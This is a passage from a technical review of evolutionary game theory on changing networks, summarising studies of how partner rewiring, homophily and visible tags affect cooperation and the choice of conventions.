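Rewiring changes the network and also gives some agents better partners than others. Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) separated these two effects in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* by studying networks that change for reasons unrelated to anyone's strategy, such as the seasons or shifts at work. They used death-birth updating and weak selection.

When ties switched between two random networks without communities, cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost than on either network alone, because cooperators do well in clusters and random changes break clusters up. Switching between a sparse and a dense network was worse for cooperation than switching between two equally dense ones, and could roughly double the required ratio. Defectors invaded the clusters whenever the network became dense. When periods of rapid change alternated with long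 quiet ones, the required ratio typically fell by about 20%, because clusters could grow in the quiet periods.

Santos and colleagues also started from a random network without communities. So the gain from rewiring in their model is very unlikely to come from change alone, and the agents' choice of partners must account for it.

Networks with communities can behave differently. In one example from Su and colleagues, half the agents form a star, the other half form a complete network, and a single tie joins the halves. If this network never changes and has at least 17 agents, no ratio is high enough for cooperation. If the halves regularly swap structures, and each agent has on average one chance to copy between swaps, cooperation succeeds above a ratio of about 7, even in very large populations.

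On a fixed network, cooperators take over the star and then get stuck, because the agent at its edge faces too many defectors. A swap turns the mostly defecting half into a star, where cooperators begin to spread. The other half becomes complete, and cooperators lose ground there, but more slowly than they gain it in the new star. Cooperators lose this advantage if swaps are so rare that one strategy usually takes over before the next swap.

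The difference was even bigger in a larger example with 1,200 agents in four stars and four complete groups, where the required ratio fell from about 188 to 3.5. These are unusual networks, but Su and colleagues also found that swaps helped when the communities were ordinary random networks, some dense and some sparse.

### Cycles and sudden collapses

Most of these models lead to a lasting outcome. *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross, 2009) describes one in which cooperation could nearly take over, then collapse and return. Its 100,000 agents had 20 neighbours on average and played a snowdrift game in which the cost was 80% of the benefit.

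Each step selects a tie at random. With probability $p$ the tie moves, and otherwise one of its agents copies the other. When a tie moves, one agent keeps it and gets a random new partner from the whole population. The agent whose strategy currently earns more, averaged over everyone who uses it, is more likely to keep the tie. This rule gives more ties to whichever strategy is earning more. It doesn't target defectors, since ties between two cooperators are selected as often as any others.

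When the rule favoured the better strategy only slightly, cooperators and defectors coexisted at a steady level whatever the rewiring speed. When it favoured that strategy strongly and rewiring was fast, the proportions of cooperators and defectors began to cycle.

Cooperation starts to rise when cooperators happen to earn a little more than defectors. Cooperators then keep more ties, so ties build up between them and raise their payoffs further, and defectors begin to copy them. Cooperation starts to fall once most agents cooperate. When a cooperator with 20 cooperating neighbours becomes a defector, it immediately profits from all 20 ties, and rewiring can remove them only one at a time. Defectors' payoffs jump, others copy them, and cooperation collapses.

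As rewiring gets faster, the cycles come closer to full cooperation and spend longer near it. In a mathematical version with an infinite population, the approach to full cooperation slows without limit once rewiring passes a critical speed, so the population spends almost all its time with nearly everyone cooperating. With strongly selective rewiring, this critical speed is about 20 tie moves for each copying event. Each copying event changes the type of about 20 ties, so at this speed copying and rewiring change ties equally fast.

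The approach to full cooperation ends at a random time in a finite population. Populations of up to about 100 agents can reach full cooperation and stay there, because no defectors are left to copy. Larger populations stay close to full cooperation for long periods, but sudden episodes of defection interrupt these periods at irregular intervals. The average share of cooperators over a long simulation would hide both states.

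Unlike those in the earlier model, the collapses don't depend on a leader. Zschaler and colleagues used average payoffs for each strategy partly to prevent single agents from collecting enormous numbers of ties. They also varied how much agents knew. When agents judged a strategy only by the payoffs of nearby agents, the cycles were small. The cycles grew when agents could see one step further, and the long periods of near-full cooperation appeared when agents knew the averages for the whole population. So the range over which agents get information can matter even when the range over which they find partners stays the same. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) reports a similar push towards full cooperation in other games on changing networks.

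### When cooperation comes in degrees

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, return to the limit of very fast ties but let each agent choose a level of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1. The strength of the tie between two agents is the average of their levels,

$$a_{ij} = \frac{x_i + x_j}{2},$$

and agent $i$ receives $a_{ij}(b x_j - c x_i)$ from agent $j$.

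This rule can arise if a coin toss repeatedly picks one agent of each pair to decide whether the two should have a tie. The agent chooses to have one if the other cooperates, but not if the other defects. A cooperator and a defector therefore have a tie half the time, when the defector decides.

Russell and colleagues call the network assortative, but the rule isn't a preference for similar agents. The table compares the rule with a simple homophilic one, in which tie strength is 1 minus the difference between the two levels.

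| Pair | Average cooperation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two full cooperators | 1 | 1 |
| Full cooperator and full defector | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two full defectors | 0 | 1 |

Under Russell and colleagues' rule, cooperators and defectors both have their strongest ties with cooperators, and defectors have no ties to each other. The network has a dense core of cooperators with defectors around its edge. Under the similarity rule, full cooperators and full defectors would form two separate groups.

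The payoffs show when more cooperation pays. Add up an agent's payoffs over the population and divide by the number of agents. If the average level of cooperation is $m$, an agent at level $x$ gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(b-c)\,m\,x - c\,x^2\right]$$

plus an amount that is the same for everyone. The first term reflects the stronger ties that cooperation brings, and the second reflects its rising cost. The best-paid level is $x = m(b-c)/2c$, or 1 if that is smaller. When $b=3c$, this level equals the average. When $b$ is larger, agents who cooperate somewhat more than average do better than those at the average. When it is smaller, those who cooperate somewhat less do better.

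With only full cooperators and full defectors, $b$ would only need to exceed $2c$ for cooperation to be stable. Partial cooperation makes the requirement stricter. In a population of full cooperators with $b=2.5$ and $c=1$, everyone gets 1.5. A full defector would get only 1.25, but an agent cooperating at level 0.75 would get 1.53.

Suppose the population starts with a share $w$ of full cooperators and the rest full defectors. The cooperators earn more if

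$$w > \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

Ties to defectors are half as strong as ties between cooperators, so $\rho = 1/2$, and the formula of Pacheco and colleagues gives the same threshold. The required share of cooperators is a half at $b=3c$, a third at $b=4c$ and a quarter at $b=5c$.

In this model, each agent moves gradually towards its neighbours' levels, and more quickly towards those of better-paid neighbours. Without noise, everyone ends up at the same level, $L$. Russell and colleagues prove that if $b$ exceeds $3c$ and the starting share lies between $c/(b-c)$ and $1-c/(b-c)$, then $L$ rises as payoffs gain influence, and approaches full cooperation. At $b=5c$ this covers starting shares from 25% to 75%.

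Cooperation gains even if payoffs have no influence at all. In that case

$$L(0) = \sqrt{\frac{w(1+w)}{2}}.$$

A population that is half cooperators ends up at 61% cooperation, and one with 20% ends up at 35%. On a complete network with equal ties, both would stay at their starting averages. Cooperation rises because agents copy those they have ties to. At the start, defectors have ties only to cooperators, so they move only towards cooperation. In the half-cooperator population, a third of each cooperator's total tie strength goes to defectors and the rest to other cooperators, so cooperators move towards defection more slowly. If ties affected only who plays whom, this advantage would disappear.

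When $b$ is below $3c$, the advantage from copying and the effect of payoffs can work against each other, and making payoffs more influential then reduces cooperation. On the complete network, the value of $b$ makes no difference, as in the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma.

Without noise, agents can't move outside the range of levels they started with. Russell and colleagues therefore added small random changes to each agent's level. In simulations of 11 agents with $b=4$ and $c=1$, the levels first came together and then drifted up towards cooperation on the fast network. With the same noise, they drifted towards defection on the complete network. Noise lets agents try slightly different levels, and the payoffs determine which spread. Russell and colleagues compare this with simulations of learning agents, where exploration has also helped cooperation emerge.

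In their numerical solutions for large populations, levels centred near 0.8 when $b$ was at least $3c$, however strongly payoffs influenced copying. Below $3c$ the centre was at roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta\,(3c-b)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures the influence of payoffs. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, raising $\beta$ from 4 to 25 lowers this estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. On the complete network, levels stayed near zero throughout.

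The proof that a stable distribution of cooperation levels exists requires a noise variance above 4, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. The numerical solutions use a variance of 0.01, and their populations avoid full defection. At realistic noise levels, then, the evidence for lasting cooperation in this model is only numerical.

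## Rewiring towards agents with the same convention, from 2006

When agents seek partners like themselves, rather than just leaving defectors, each side of a disagreement gathers together, and the population may divide into groups that keep different conventions. The simplest model of this process involves no game. In 2006, Holme and Newman, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, gave each agent an opinion and let it either copy a neighbour or move a tie to someone who already agreed with it.

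### Copy or rewire

Each step starts with a random agent. With probability $\phi$, the agent picks one of its ties at random and moves the other end to a random agent with the same opinion. Otherwise, it copies the opinion of a random neighbour. In the main simulations, agents had four neighbours on average and each opinion started with about ten holders, so a population of 3,200 began with about 320 opinions.

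Both moves tend to reduce the number of ties between agents who disagree, and a run ends when no such ties are left. If agents only copy ($\phi = 0$), the network keeps its original shape. In a random network with four neighbours per agent, about 98% of agents belong to a single connected part, so nearly everyone ends up with the same opinion. If agents only rewire ($\phi = 1$), nobody changes their mind, and the ten or so agents who started with each opinion form a separate group.

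The change between these outcomes is abrupt in large populations. Holme and Newman put the critical value at $\phi = 0.458$, or about 0.85 tie moves for each act of copying. Below this value, one opinion spreads to a substantial fraction of the population, however large the population is, while above it the network splits into many small groups, each sharing one opinion. The critical value varied with the number of neighbours and opinions.

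Rewiring also makes agreement much faster. When agents only copy, the number of updates each agent needs grows in proportion to the population, so a population ten times as large takes about ten times as long. At the critical value, a population ten times as large takes only about four times as long, though the time varies greatly between runs. When agents only rewire, the population gets rid of its disagreements by splitting, and the time grows only with the logarithm of the population.

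These results came from simulations. *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* (2015) proves similar results for networks with many ties, without establishing a sharp transition. The details also depend on whom agents rewire to. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) finds a series of transitions when agents rewire to random partners instead of like-minded ones.

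### Two conventions in two clusters

In a coordination game, agents have a reason to prefer partners with their own convention, since only matching pairs earn a payoff. Tomassini and Pestelacci studied this case in *Coordination Games on Dynamical Networks* (2010). Two followers of convention A get $a$ each, two followers of B get $1-a$ each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The simulations had 1,000 agents with six neighbours on average. On its turn, an agent might switch to the best reply to its neighbours, and with probability $q$ it tried to replace a tie.

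The agents don't look for similar partners directly. Each agent gives every tie a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After a game, the strength changes by

$$\frac{\text{payoff received} - \text{payoff if the partner had played the other strategy}}{\text{number of neighbours} \times \text{range of possible payoffs}}.$$

For an A-follower with six neighbours, a match adds 1/6 to a tie's strength and a mismatch subtracts 1/6, so three mismatches reduce a new tie to zero. For a B-follower at $a = 0.65$, the changes are about half as large because there is less to gain from matching on B. Agents mostly try to drop weak ties, though the partner can resist. They then ask a neighbour they trust for an introduction to one of its neighbours. The rule is homophilic in effect, because ties between agents with the same convention last and lead to more such ties.

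When the two conventions had equal payoffs and each started with half the population, the agents sorted themselves into two large clusters. In a smaller example with 100 agents, the share of agents using each convention stabilised within 500 steps, while the network was still disordered. Small clusters then formed and merged into two. Eventually, all ties between the two clusters could disappear.

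More surprisingly, the convention with the lower payoff could survive. A well-mixed population that starts with equal shares of A and B ends up following A whenever $a$ is above one half. On the changing network, B survived when the payoff gap was moderate, and faster rewiring allowed it to survive a larger gap.

The best-reply rule helps to explain why. An agent prefers A when the share of its neighbours who follow A exceeds $1-a$. At $a = 0.65$, a B-follower with six neighbours will switch if three of them follow A, but not if only two do. If it replaces one of those three with another B-follower before it reconsiders its strategy, it has no reason to switch. Faster rewiring gives more B-followers the chance to do this. Tomassini and Pestelacci had found that existing communities on fixed networks could protect a lower-payoff convention in the same way, whereas here the agents form the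 communities themselves by rewiring.

Rewiring can also help the better convention. If A starts with 25% of a well-mixed population, it spreads only when $a$ exceeds 0.75, which corresponds to a payoff gap of 0.5. On the changing network, B kept its majority only when the gap was below 0.3. Early followers of A who find each other lose less from mismatches, just as they do under assortment.

Tomassini and Pestelacci also disturbed a population that had already divided into two clusters. They made a connected set of agents in one cluster switch to the other convention. The clusters broke up into several smaller ones with mixed membership, and then two uniform clusters formed again, but their sizes were different from before.

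### Dropping unlike partners, then choosing at random

Holme and Newman's agents drop ties at random and choose new partners who share their convention. In *Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection* (González Casado, Sánchez and San Miguel, 2022), agents instead drop only partners who follow the other convention, and replace them without regard to convention.

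The simulations had 1,000 agents, half following each convention, with an average of 30 neighbours each. Each step picks a random agent and one of its neighbours. If the two follow different conventions, the agent replaces the tie with probability $p$. Otherwise it may change its convention under one of two update rules. Under the first, it copies that same neighbour with a probability proportional to the neighbour's payoff advantage. Under the second, it copies whichever neighbour earned most. A run stops when no tie joins agents with different conventions.

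If agents drop only neighbours with a different convention, the network splits by convention even when they choose new partners at random, provided they don't convert each other first. Ties between agents with the same convention never move, and a tie between agents who differ can keep moving until it joins two who agree. If both conventions are equally common, this takes two moves on average.

The path to a split depends on the update rule. The table describes the results for two equally good conventions.

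| Rewiring probability $p$ | Compare with one random neighbour | Copy the best-paid neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Everyone follows one convention | Usually the same, but sometimes a group of about 50 splits off |
| About 0.7 to 0.8 | Some runs end with one convention and others split in two | One large group and up to about 20 fragments, many with only one or two agents |
| About 0.9 | Two groups | Two large groups and some small fragments |
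| Close to 1 | Two groups of similar size | Two groups of similar size |

When agents compared themselves with one neighbour, the outcome varied most between runs at a $p$ of about 0.73 to 0.76. Groups of about 50 form under the other rule because, if one agent earns more than anyone else its neighbours know, all 30 or so of them may copy it. Those neighbours are also linked to others who follow the same convention, so the surviving group is somewhat larger than 31.

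The threshold of about 0.7 isn't directly comparable with Holme and Newman's 0.458, because in the newer model $p$ applies only when two neighbours differ, and an agent that doesn't rewire will often keep its convention. The split came at a lower $p$ in networks with 10 or 20 neighbours per agent, because fewer ties held the two sides together.

González Casado and colleagues then gave the two conventions different payoffs. Two A-followers get 1 each, and two B-followers get 0 each. When an A-follower meets a B-follower, the A-follower gets $S$, which is negative, and the B-follower gets $T$, which is below 1. A is always payoff-dominant, but B is risk-dominant when $T > 1+S$. On a fixed network with 30 neighbours per agent, agents who compared themselves with one neighbour always ended up with the risk-dominant convention.

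Moderate rewiring could change this. With $T = 0.5$, the game is a stag hunt in which hare hunting is risk-dominant for any $S$ below $-0.5$. A well-mixed population needs a starting share of

$$x^* = \frac{-S}{0.5 - S}$$

stag hunters before stag hunting spreads. This is 50% at $S=-0.5$ and 75% at $S=-1.5$. For values of $S$ between these two, there was a range of rewiring probabilities at which the entire population ended up hunting stag after starting with half. The closer $S$ was to $-0.5$, the less rewiring it took. Below $-1.5$ there was no such range, and raising $p$ led straight from universal hare hunting to a split.

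González Casado and colleagues explain that rewiring lets stag hunters meet each other before their neighbours convert them. Stag hunters who meet raise each other's payoffs, and others then start to copy them. If rewiring is too fast, though, stag hunters lose contact with the other agents before converting them. The better convention therefore does best at an intermediate rewiring speed.

The required share in a well-mixed population doesn't fully determine whether such a range exists. At $S=-2.5$ and $T=-0.5$ this share is 62.5%, but the population went directly from following B to splitting.

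A split can also preserve a convention that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant. At $S=T=-1.5$, A is both, and everyone adopts it when rewiring is slow. When rewiring is fast enough to split the network, the smaller group still follows B. These results all come from random networks of one size, so the exact thresholds may not hold for much larger populations.

### Why a stag hunt may not split

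Tomassini and Pestelacci also simulated stag hunts, with the same rule for strengthening and weakening ties. In their pure coordination game two groups could last, but every stag hunt ended with the whole population following one convention. They point out that a mixed population is unstable in a stag hunt, but it is also unstable in a pure coordination game, so this can't be the whole explanation.

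A better explanation comes from the payoffs. In their stag hunts, a hare hunter gets $T$, which is usually above zero, from a stag hunter and nothing from another hare hunter. Hare hunters are therefore dissatisfied with each other and keep looking for stag hunters. A tie rule based on payoffs then leads agents to avoid defectors, and hare hunters can't hold a group of their own together. In González Casado and colleagues' model, hare hunters drop stag hunters just because they differ, even when $T=0.5$ and leaving lowers their own payoff. The two models differ in other ways, such as the number of neighbours, but the tie rule is a likely reason why González Casado and colleagues' model can split in a stag hunt and the other doesn't.

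Rewiring still helped stag hunters. *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi, 2008) had used nearly the same tie rule with agents who copy their neighbours. In one of its games, $R=1$, $T=2/3$, $P=1/3$ and $S=0$, so stag hunting needs a share of one half to spread in a well-mixed population, and the simulations started at that share. With slow rewiring ($q=0.2$), roughly half the population hunted stag on average across the runs. With $q=0.5$ or $0.8$, stag hunting took over. In Tomassini and Pestelacci's later simulations, it could take over for some payoffs even from a starting share of 5%.

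In the prisoner's dilemma, every run by Pestelacci and colleagues also ended in a uniform population, either of cooperators or of defectors. Cooperators formed dense clusters around well-connected agents, and their ties hardly changed once everyone cooperated. Defectors were dissatisfied with all their partners and constantly replaced them with other defectors, so the network came to look almost random. They never changed strategy because they had no cooperators to copy.

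### When defectors keep each other

What changes if defectors do hold on to each other? In the earlier example based on the model of Pacheco and colleagues, this raised the starting share that cooperation needs from 20% to about 43%. More generally, if a tie between two defectors exists for a share $d$ of the time, cooperation in that example spreads above a share of

$$\frac{d}{1.2 + d}.$$

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the required share stays at 25% whatever $d$ is, because mutual defection has a payoff of zero. The table compares the two games when ties between two cooperators exist 90% of the time and ties between a cooperator and a defector exist 30% of the time.

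| Share of time that two defectors have a tie | Starting share needed, $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ | Starting share needed, $b=3$, $c=1$ | Cooperators among a defector's neighbours when half the population cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above zero | 25% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 25% | 25% |

In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, agents can copy anyone in the population. The last column would matter if they could copy only their neighbours. Defectors with $d = 0.9$ would then compare themselves with a cooperator one time in four, and those with $d = 0$ would do so every time. Homophily among defectors can therefore protect defection even where it doesn't raise their payoffs.

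The 43% result also depends on agents comparing total payoffs. If they compare average payoff per tie instead, defectors do better at every share of cooperators at $d = 0.3$, but at $d = 0.9$ cooperators do better when they make up between 21% and 66% of the population. A population that starts within or above that range then settles at about two-thirds cooperators. A tie to another defector adds to a defector's total but lowers its average, because it yields only 1, while a tie to a cooperator yields 5. Homophily among defectors can therefore hurt or help cooperation, depending on whether agents compare totals or averages.

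Defectors have little reason to seek out other defectors. *A minimal model for the emergence of cooperation in randomly growing networks* (2016) notes that both strategies benefit from ties to cooperators, so grouping with one's own kind helps only cooperators. Defectors may still end up together because nobody else accepts them, because they prefer a poor partner to none, or because they choose partners by a visible trait they happen to share.

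Few studies seem to have tested strict same-strategy rewiring in the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors also drop cooperating partners for other defectors. Many of the best-known models use rules that work against defectors. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (2017), agents can switch partners when a neighbour exploits them. In *Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics*, changes to the network increased ties between cooperators and sharply reduced ties between defectors. People may behave similarly. Ahn (2011), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, reports an experiment in which defectors moved from partner to partner around a dense core of cooperators. The success of cooperation in such studies doesn't show that it would succeed if defectors kept their ties to each other.

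### How each kind of group survives a mistake

Suppose strict same-strategy rewiring has divided a population into cooperators and defectors, with no ties between the two groups. Without mistakes, both groups last forever, because nobody has a neighbour with a different strategy to copy. A single mistake affects the two groups very differently.

Suppose every agent has ten neighbours, and a cooperator gives up $c=1$ for each neighbour to receive $b=3$. If one member of the defecting group starts to cooperate, it loses 10 and receives nothing, while each of its neighbours gains 3. The neighbours have no reason to copy it, and it will probably go back to defecting without the group having to do anything.

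If one member of the cooperating group starts to defect, it earns 30, while its neighbours earn 17 and the other members earn 20. The neighbours are then likely to copy the defector unless they lose contact with it first, so the group's survival depends on whether copying or rewiring happens sooner.

Let $u$ be the chance that a given neighbour copies the defector before the tie between them breaks. The first defector converts $10u$ neighbours on average. Each convert has nine other cooperating neighbours, so it converts up to $9u$ of them. Defection dies out if $9u$ is below 1, which means that ties to defectors must break more than eight times as fast as neighbours copy them. If $u = 1/20$, one mistake produces about two defectors, including the first. If $u = 1/5$, each convert produces almost two more, and the group may collapse.

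This calculation assumes that defectors find no new cooperators to exploit, and it leaves out two effects that help the group. A defector's payoff drops as its neighbours leave, which makes others less likely to copy it. Cooperators who turn to defection in a tightly knit group also share many of their neighbours, so they have fewer new cooperators to convert. In simulations with a different rule, *Different reactions to adverse neighborhoods in games of cooperation* (2012) finds that cooperators inside a cluster attract ties from those at its edge, which raises payoffs both inside and at the edge and leaves nearby defectors with little to exploit. Defectors who get in become weak once their neighbours have defected too.

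Strict homophily makes it easier in one respect to expel defectors. When agents rewire away from defectors, a defector tries to keep its cooperating partners, and in the model of Santos and colleagues it could sometimes block them from leaving. Under a strict same-strategy rule, a new defector also wants to leave its cooperating partners, because they no longer share its strategy, and it can link to the existing defectors instead.

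### Is persistence evolutionary stability?

A cooperating group that lasts because its members have never seen a defector is not evolutionarily stable, since a defector among them would do better than they do. If the group reliably expels defectors, cooperation combined with rewiring may be stable in a broader sense, but cooperation alone is not.

The defecting group is evolutionarily stable, and so is a group that follows the worse of two conventions in a coordination game. Both can resist single newcomers without being isolated, but they need isolation to resist larger groups of cooperators, or of followers of the better convention, who could earn more by dealing with each other and so tempt others to copy them.

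A group that lasts because its members have no contact with an alternative is therefore more clearly described as persisting through isolation, and as evolutionarily stable only if it would also resist newcomers. If a simulation stops when no ties between unlike agents remain, its results can't show whether a group is evolutionarily stable or only isolated.

Tomassini and Pestelacci came closer to testing stability when they let agents choose the wrong strategy 1% of the time. When the two conventions started with equal shares of the population, these mistakes hardly changed the results, so the lower-payoff convention could still survive a moderate payoff gap. But when the higher-payoff convention started with 25% of the population, it did much better with mistakes than without them. For $q$ above 0.4, it did almost as well as if it had started with half.

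Tomassini and Pestelacci present these simulations as a check on stochastic stability, but they used a single error rate instead of making errors progressively rarer, and ran the simulations for only about 5,500 steps per agent. Two groups with different conventions that last through such a run could still settle on one convention later.

### New ties between groups

Mistakes also affect the network. With an error rate of 1%, Tomassini and Pestelacci's two clusters almost never separated completely, because an agent that briefly followed the other convention could gain ties to the other cluster. The clusters were still easy to recognise.

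Random new ties have a similar effect. Li, Mobilia and colleagues (2021), in *How does homophily shape the topology of a dynamic network?*, studied agents whose opinions never change. Each agent adds ties when it has fewer than it wants and cuts them when it has more. It accepts a possible new tie with probability $(1+J)/2$ if the other agent agrees with it and $(1-J)/2$ if not. When it considers cutting a tie, these probabilities are reversed. For two groups of equal size, the share of ties that join agents who disagree settles at

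$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{1+J^2}.$$

Without homophily ($J=0$), half of all ties join agents with different conventions. This share falls to 10% at $J=0.5$ and 1.2% at $J=0.8$. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, 1.2% is about 60 ties. The network separates completely only at $J=1$, when agents never form a tie with someone who disagrees and never cut one with someone who agrees. In González Casado and colleagues' model, the network can split even when agents accept unlike partners, because they never drop a partner who is like them. In Li and colleagues' model, agents do drop such partners whenever $J$ is below 1, which keeps creating chances for new ties between agents with different conventions.

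The effect of a few ties between agents with different conventions depends on how agents choose their strategies. In a coordination game, an agent who makes the best reply keeps its convention if all but one of its neighbours share it. The worse convention can therefore survive steady contact with the better one, as long as few ties link the two groups. An agent who copies successful neighbours may switch because of a single neighbour with a different convention.

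A single tie to an established group of defectors is less dangerous for cooperators than a mistake inside their own group. Suppose a random new tie joins a cooperator to a defector, and each already has ten neighbours of its own kind. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the cooperator earns 19 and the defector earns 3, so if one copies the other, the defector will probably copy the cooperator. The defector would need ties to at least seven such cooperators to earn more than each of them.

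A defector who switches because of that tie then gains 2 from the cooperator but loses 10 by helping its old neighbours, for a total of $-8$. It is likely to switch back unless it can quickly replace those neighbours with cooperators. Same-strategy rewiring lets it do this, so a cooperating group could recruit defectors one at a time. But the same rule makes the ties between cooperators and defectors that would start this process rare, because both sides avoid unlike partners.

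Agents can also learn about conventions that none of their neighbours follow. *Coevolutionary dynamics with global fields* (Cosenza and Herrera-Diestra, 2022) adds a shared source of opinion, such as mass media, to Holme and Newman's model. When an agent would otherwise copy a neighbour, it instead adopts the source's opinion with probability $B$. The source promotes either one fixed opinion or whichever opinion is currently most common.

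Both kinds of source raised the critical rewiring rate, even at $B=0.003$. In another test, Cosenza and Herrera-Diestra started with populations that had already broken into small groups, at a rewiring probability of 0.6. Once the influence was strong enough, the groups rejoined, because agents in different groups adopted the same opinion from the source and became acceptable partners for each other. A fixed message was slightly more effective than one that followed the majority. The source had the same effect whether or not its opinion was good, so reconnecting groups this way would not by itself favour the better convention.

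### Fewer chances to learn to cooperate

The isolation of defectors also affects how they learn. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022) studies this with 160 agents in 20 groups. At the start, 40% of agents are fairly willing to cooperate, and the others want to see much more cooperation before they join in. Agents play a group dilemma and can occasionally change groups. They also play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with partners from a separate, fixed network. Agents become more likely to repeat actions that brought them high payoffs, rather than copying each other.

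When the pair network was random, the less cooperative agents often met cooperators and learned to cooperate with them. In the homophilous network, ties between agents of the same type were about 1.5 times as likely as ties between different types, and two partners played only if they had both cooperated or both defected last time. In this network, the less cooperative agents mostly met each other and cooperated much less in pairs. Agents who were willing to cooperate from the start cooperated about as much in pairs in both networks.

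The homophilous network did make it easier to tell willing agents from unwilling ones by their behaviour in pairs. This mattered when the only other information available was how well an agent's last group had cooperated, because a willing agent from an uncooperative group then looked like a bad partner. On the random network, behaviour in pairs helped little because nearly everyone had learned to cooperate in them. On the homophilous network, willing agents could recognise each other and move into the same groups, where they cooperated more. This raised cooperation in the population as a whole.

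The less cooperative agents did no worse in their groups than before, possibly because the pair network was fixed. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* suggests that if agents could choose these ties too, cooperators might leave the less cooperative agents to deal only with each other, which could make those agents less likely to learn to cooperate in groups as well. The benefit also disappeared when agents played in pairs much more often, since the less cooperative ones then learned to cooperate even on the homophilous network. In a version with neither regrouping nor a pair network, the population cooperated most when groups stayed together for more than 10,000 rounds, whatever their mix of agents.

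## Choosing partners by a visible trait, from 2009

So far, agents who choose their partners have known how those partners behave, and have dropped those who defect or follow the other convention. But agents often can't see a stranger's strategy, and may see only a label, such as an accent, a style of dress or a badge of membership. Under the assortment rule, sorting by label helps cooperators only if label and strategy are correlated. The main problem is therefore to explain how such a correlation could arise, and whether it lasts once defectors carry the label too.

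### Tags and green beards

Biologists first met the problem in a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The carriers help each other, so the gene spreads. But a mutant that had the beard and didn't help would receive help without giving any, and would spread even faster.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) simulated this idea in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*. Each agent had a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1. It helped a partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Agents copied both the tag and the tolerance of more successful agents, with occasional mutations. They came to help in most encounters, although they had no memory and met at random.

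Roberts and Sherratt (2002) objected in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* that tolerance in this model could never fall below zero, so every agent had to help partners with exactly its own tag. Copying produced many such partners. The model therefore ruled out a mutant that has the beard but doesn't help. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed this mutant, cooperation collapsed.

Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, allowed defection but put their agents on a grid. An agent inherited one of four colours, a strategy towards its own colour and a strategy towards other colours. About three quarters of the agents came to help their own colour and defect against the rest. However, offspring lived next to their parents, so neighbours of the same colour were often relatives with the same strategy. This makes it hard to tell how much cooperation there could be with colours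 but no grid. Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008) reviewed the early tag models in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity* and concluded that cooperation was difficult to obtain in well-mixed populations.

### A trait inherited together with a strategy

Their own model, published in 2009, was an exception. Everyone meets everyone equally often, and defectors can carry any trait. The trait can be any whole number. A cooperator helps only agents with exactly the same trait, and a defector helps nobody. Offspring inherit their parent's strategy and trait, except that the trait sometimes changes by one and the strategy occasionally changes at random.

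Two agents with the same trait probably have a recent common ancestor, and so probably have the same strategy. The condition for cooperation measures how much more probable this is than for two random agents. Under weak selection, cooperators are more common than defectors if

$$b\,(g-h) > c\,(z-h).$$

Here $z$ is the chance that two random agents share a trait, and $g$ is the chance that they share both a trait and a strategy. The last term, $h$, is the chance that two agents share a trait while one of them shares a strategy with a random third agent. In a population of $N$, if strategies change with a small probability $u$ at each birth and traits change often, then

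$$g = z\left(1 - \frac{Nu}{2}\right), \qquad h = z\left(1 - \frac{(2+\sqrt3)\,Nu}{4}\right).$$

For example, let $Nu = 0.1$. An agent then differs in strategy from a partner with the same trait 5% of the time, and from a random member of the population 9.3% of the time. Putting both expressions into the condition cancels $z$ and $Nu$ and leaves

$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt3} \approx 2.15.$$

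In terms of the assortment rule, a shared trait is worth an $r$ of about 0.46.

Defectors constantly weaken the correlation. Whenever a cooperator's offspring starts to defect, it shares its relatives' trait and can exploit them, and its own offspring can spread among them. But some cooperators' offspring have meanwhile moved to neighbouring traits, which defectors may not have reached yet. Cooperators therefore do better when traits change often and strategies change rarely. With one strategy change every two generations and traits that always move, Antal and colleagues put the critical ratio at about 2.57 in a large population.

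Agents may rarely help each other even when the critical ratio is low. The chance that two agents share a trait is $1/\sqrt{8Nv}$, where $v$ is the probability of a step in each direction. With $N = 1{,}000$ agents and $v = 0.25$, this is about 2%, so even if every agent is a cooperator, they refuse to help in about 98% of encounters.

### Playing only with one's own label

*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) replaces the endless line with a fixed number of labels, $M$. Agents play only with others who have the same label, and add up their payoffs. Reproduction, or copying, takes place across the whole population. At each step, an agent becomes a parent with a probability that rises with its total payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. The offspring usually inherits its parent's strategy and label, but each can change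 to a random one.

A strategy here is a probability of cooperating, and selection favours cooperation if the average probability exceeds one half. For general payoffs, the condition has the same form as on a fixed network,

$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P.$$

Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the average numbers of strategy changes and label changes in $N$ births, which is one generation. The structure coefficient is then

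$$\sigma = \frac{(\mu+\nu+1)\,[M(\mu+2\nu+3)+\nu(\mu+\nu+2)]}{(\mu+\nu+3)\,[M(\mu+1)+\nu(\mu+\nu+2)]}.$$

With one label, or with labels that never change, $\sigma$ is 1 and the labels make no difference. In the $b, c$ game the condition becomes

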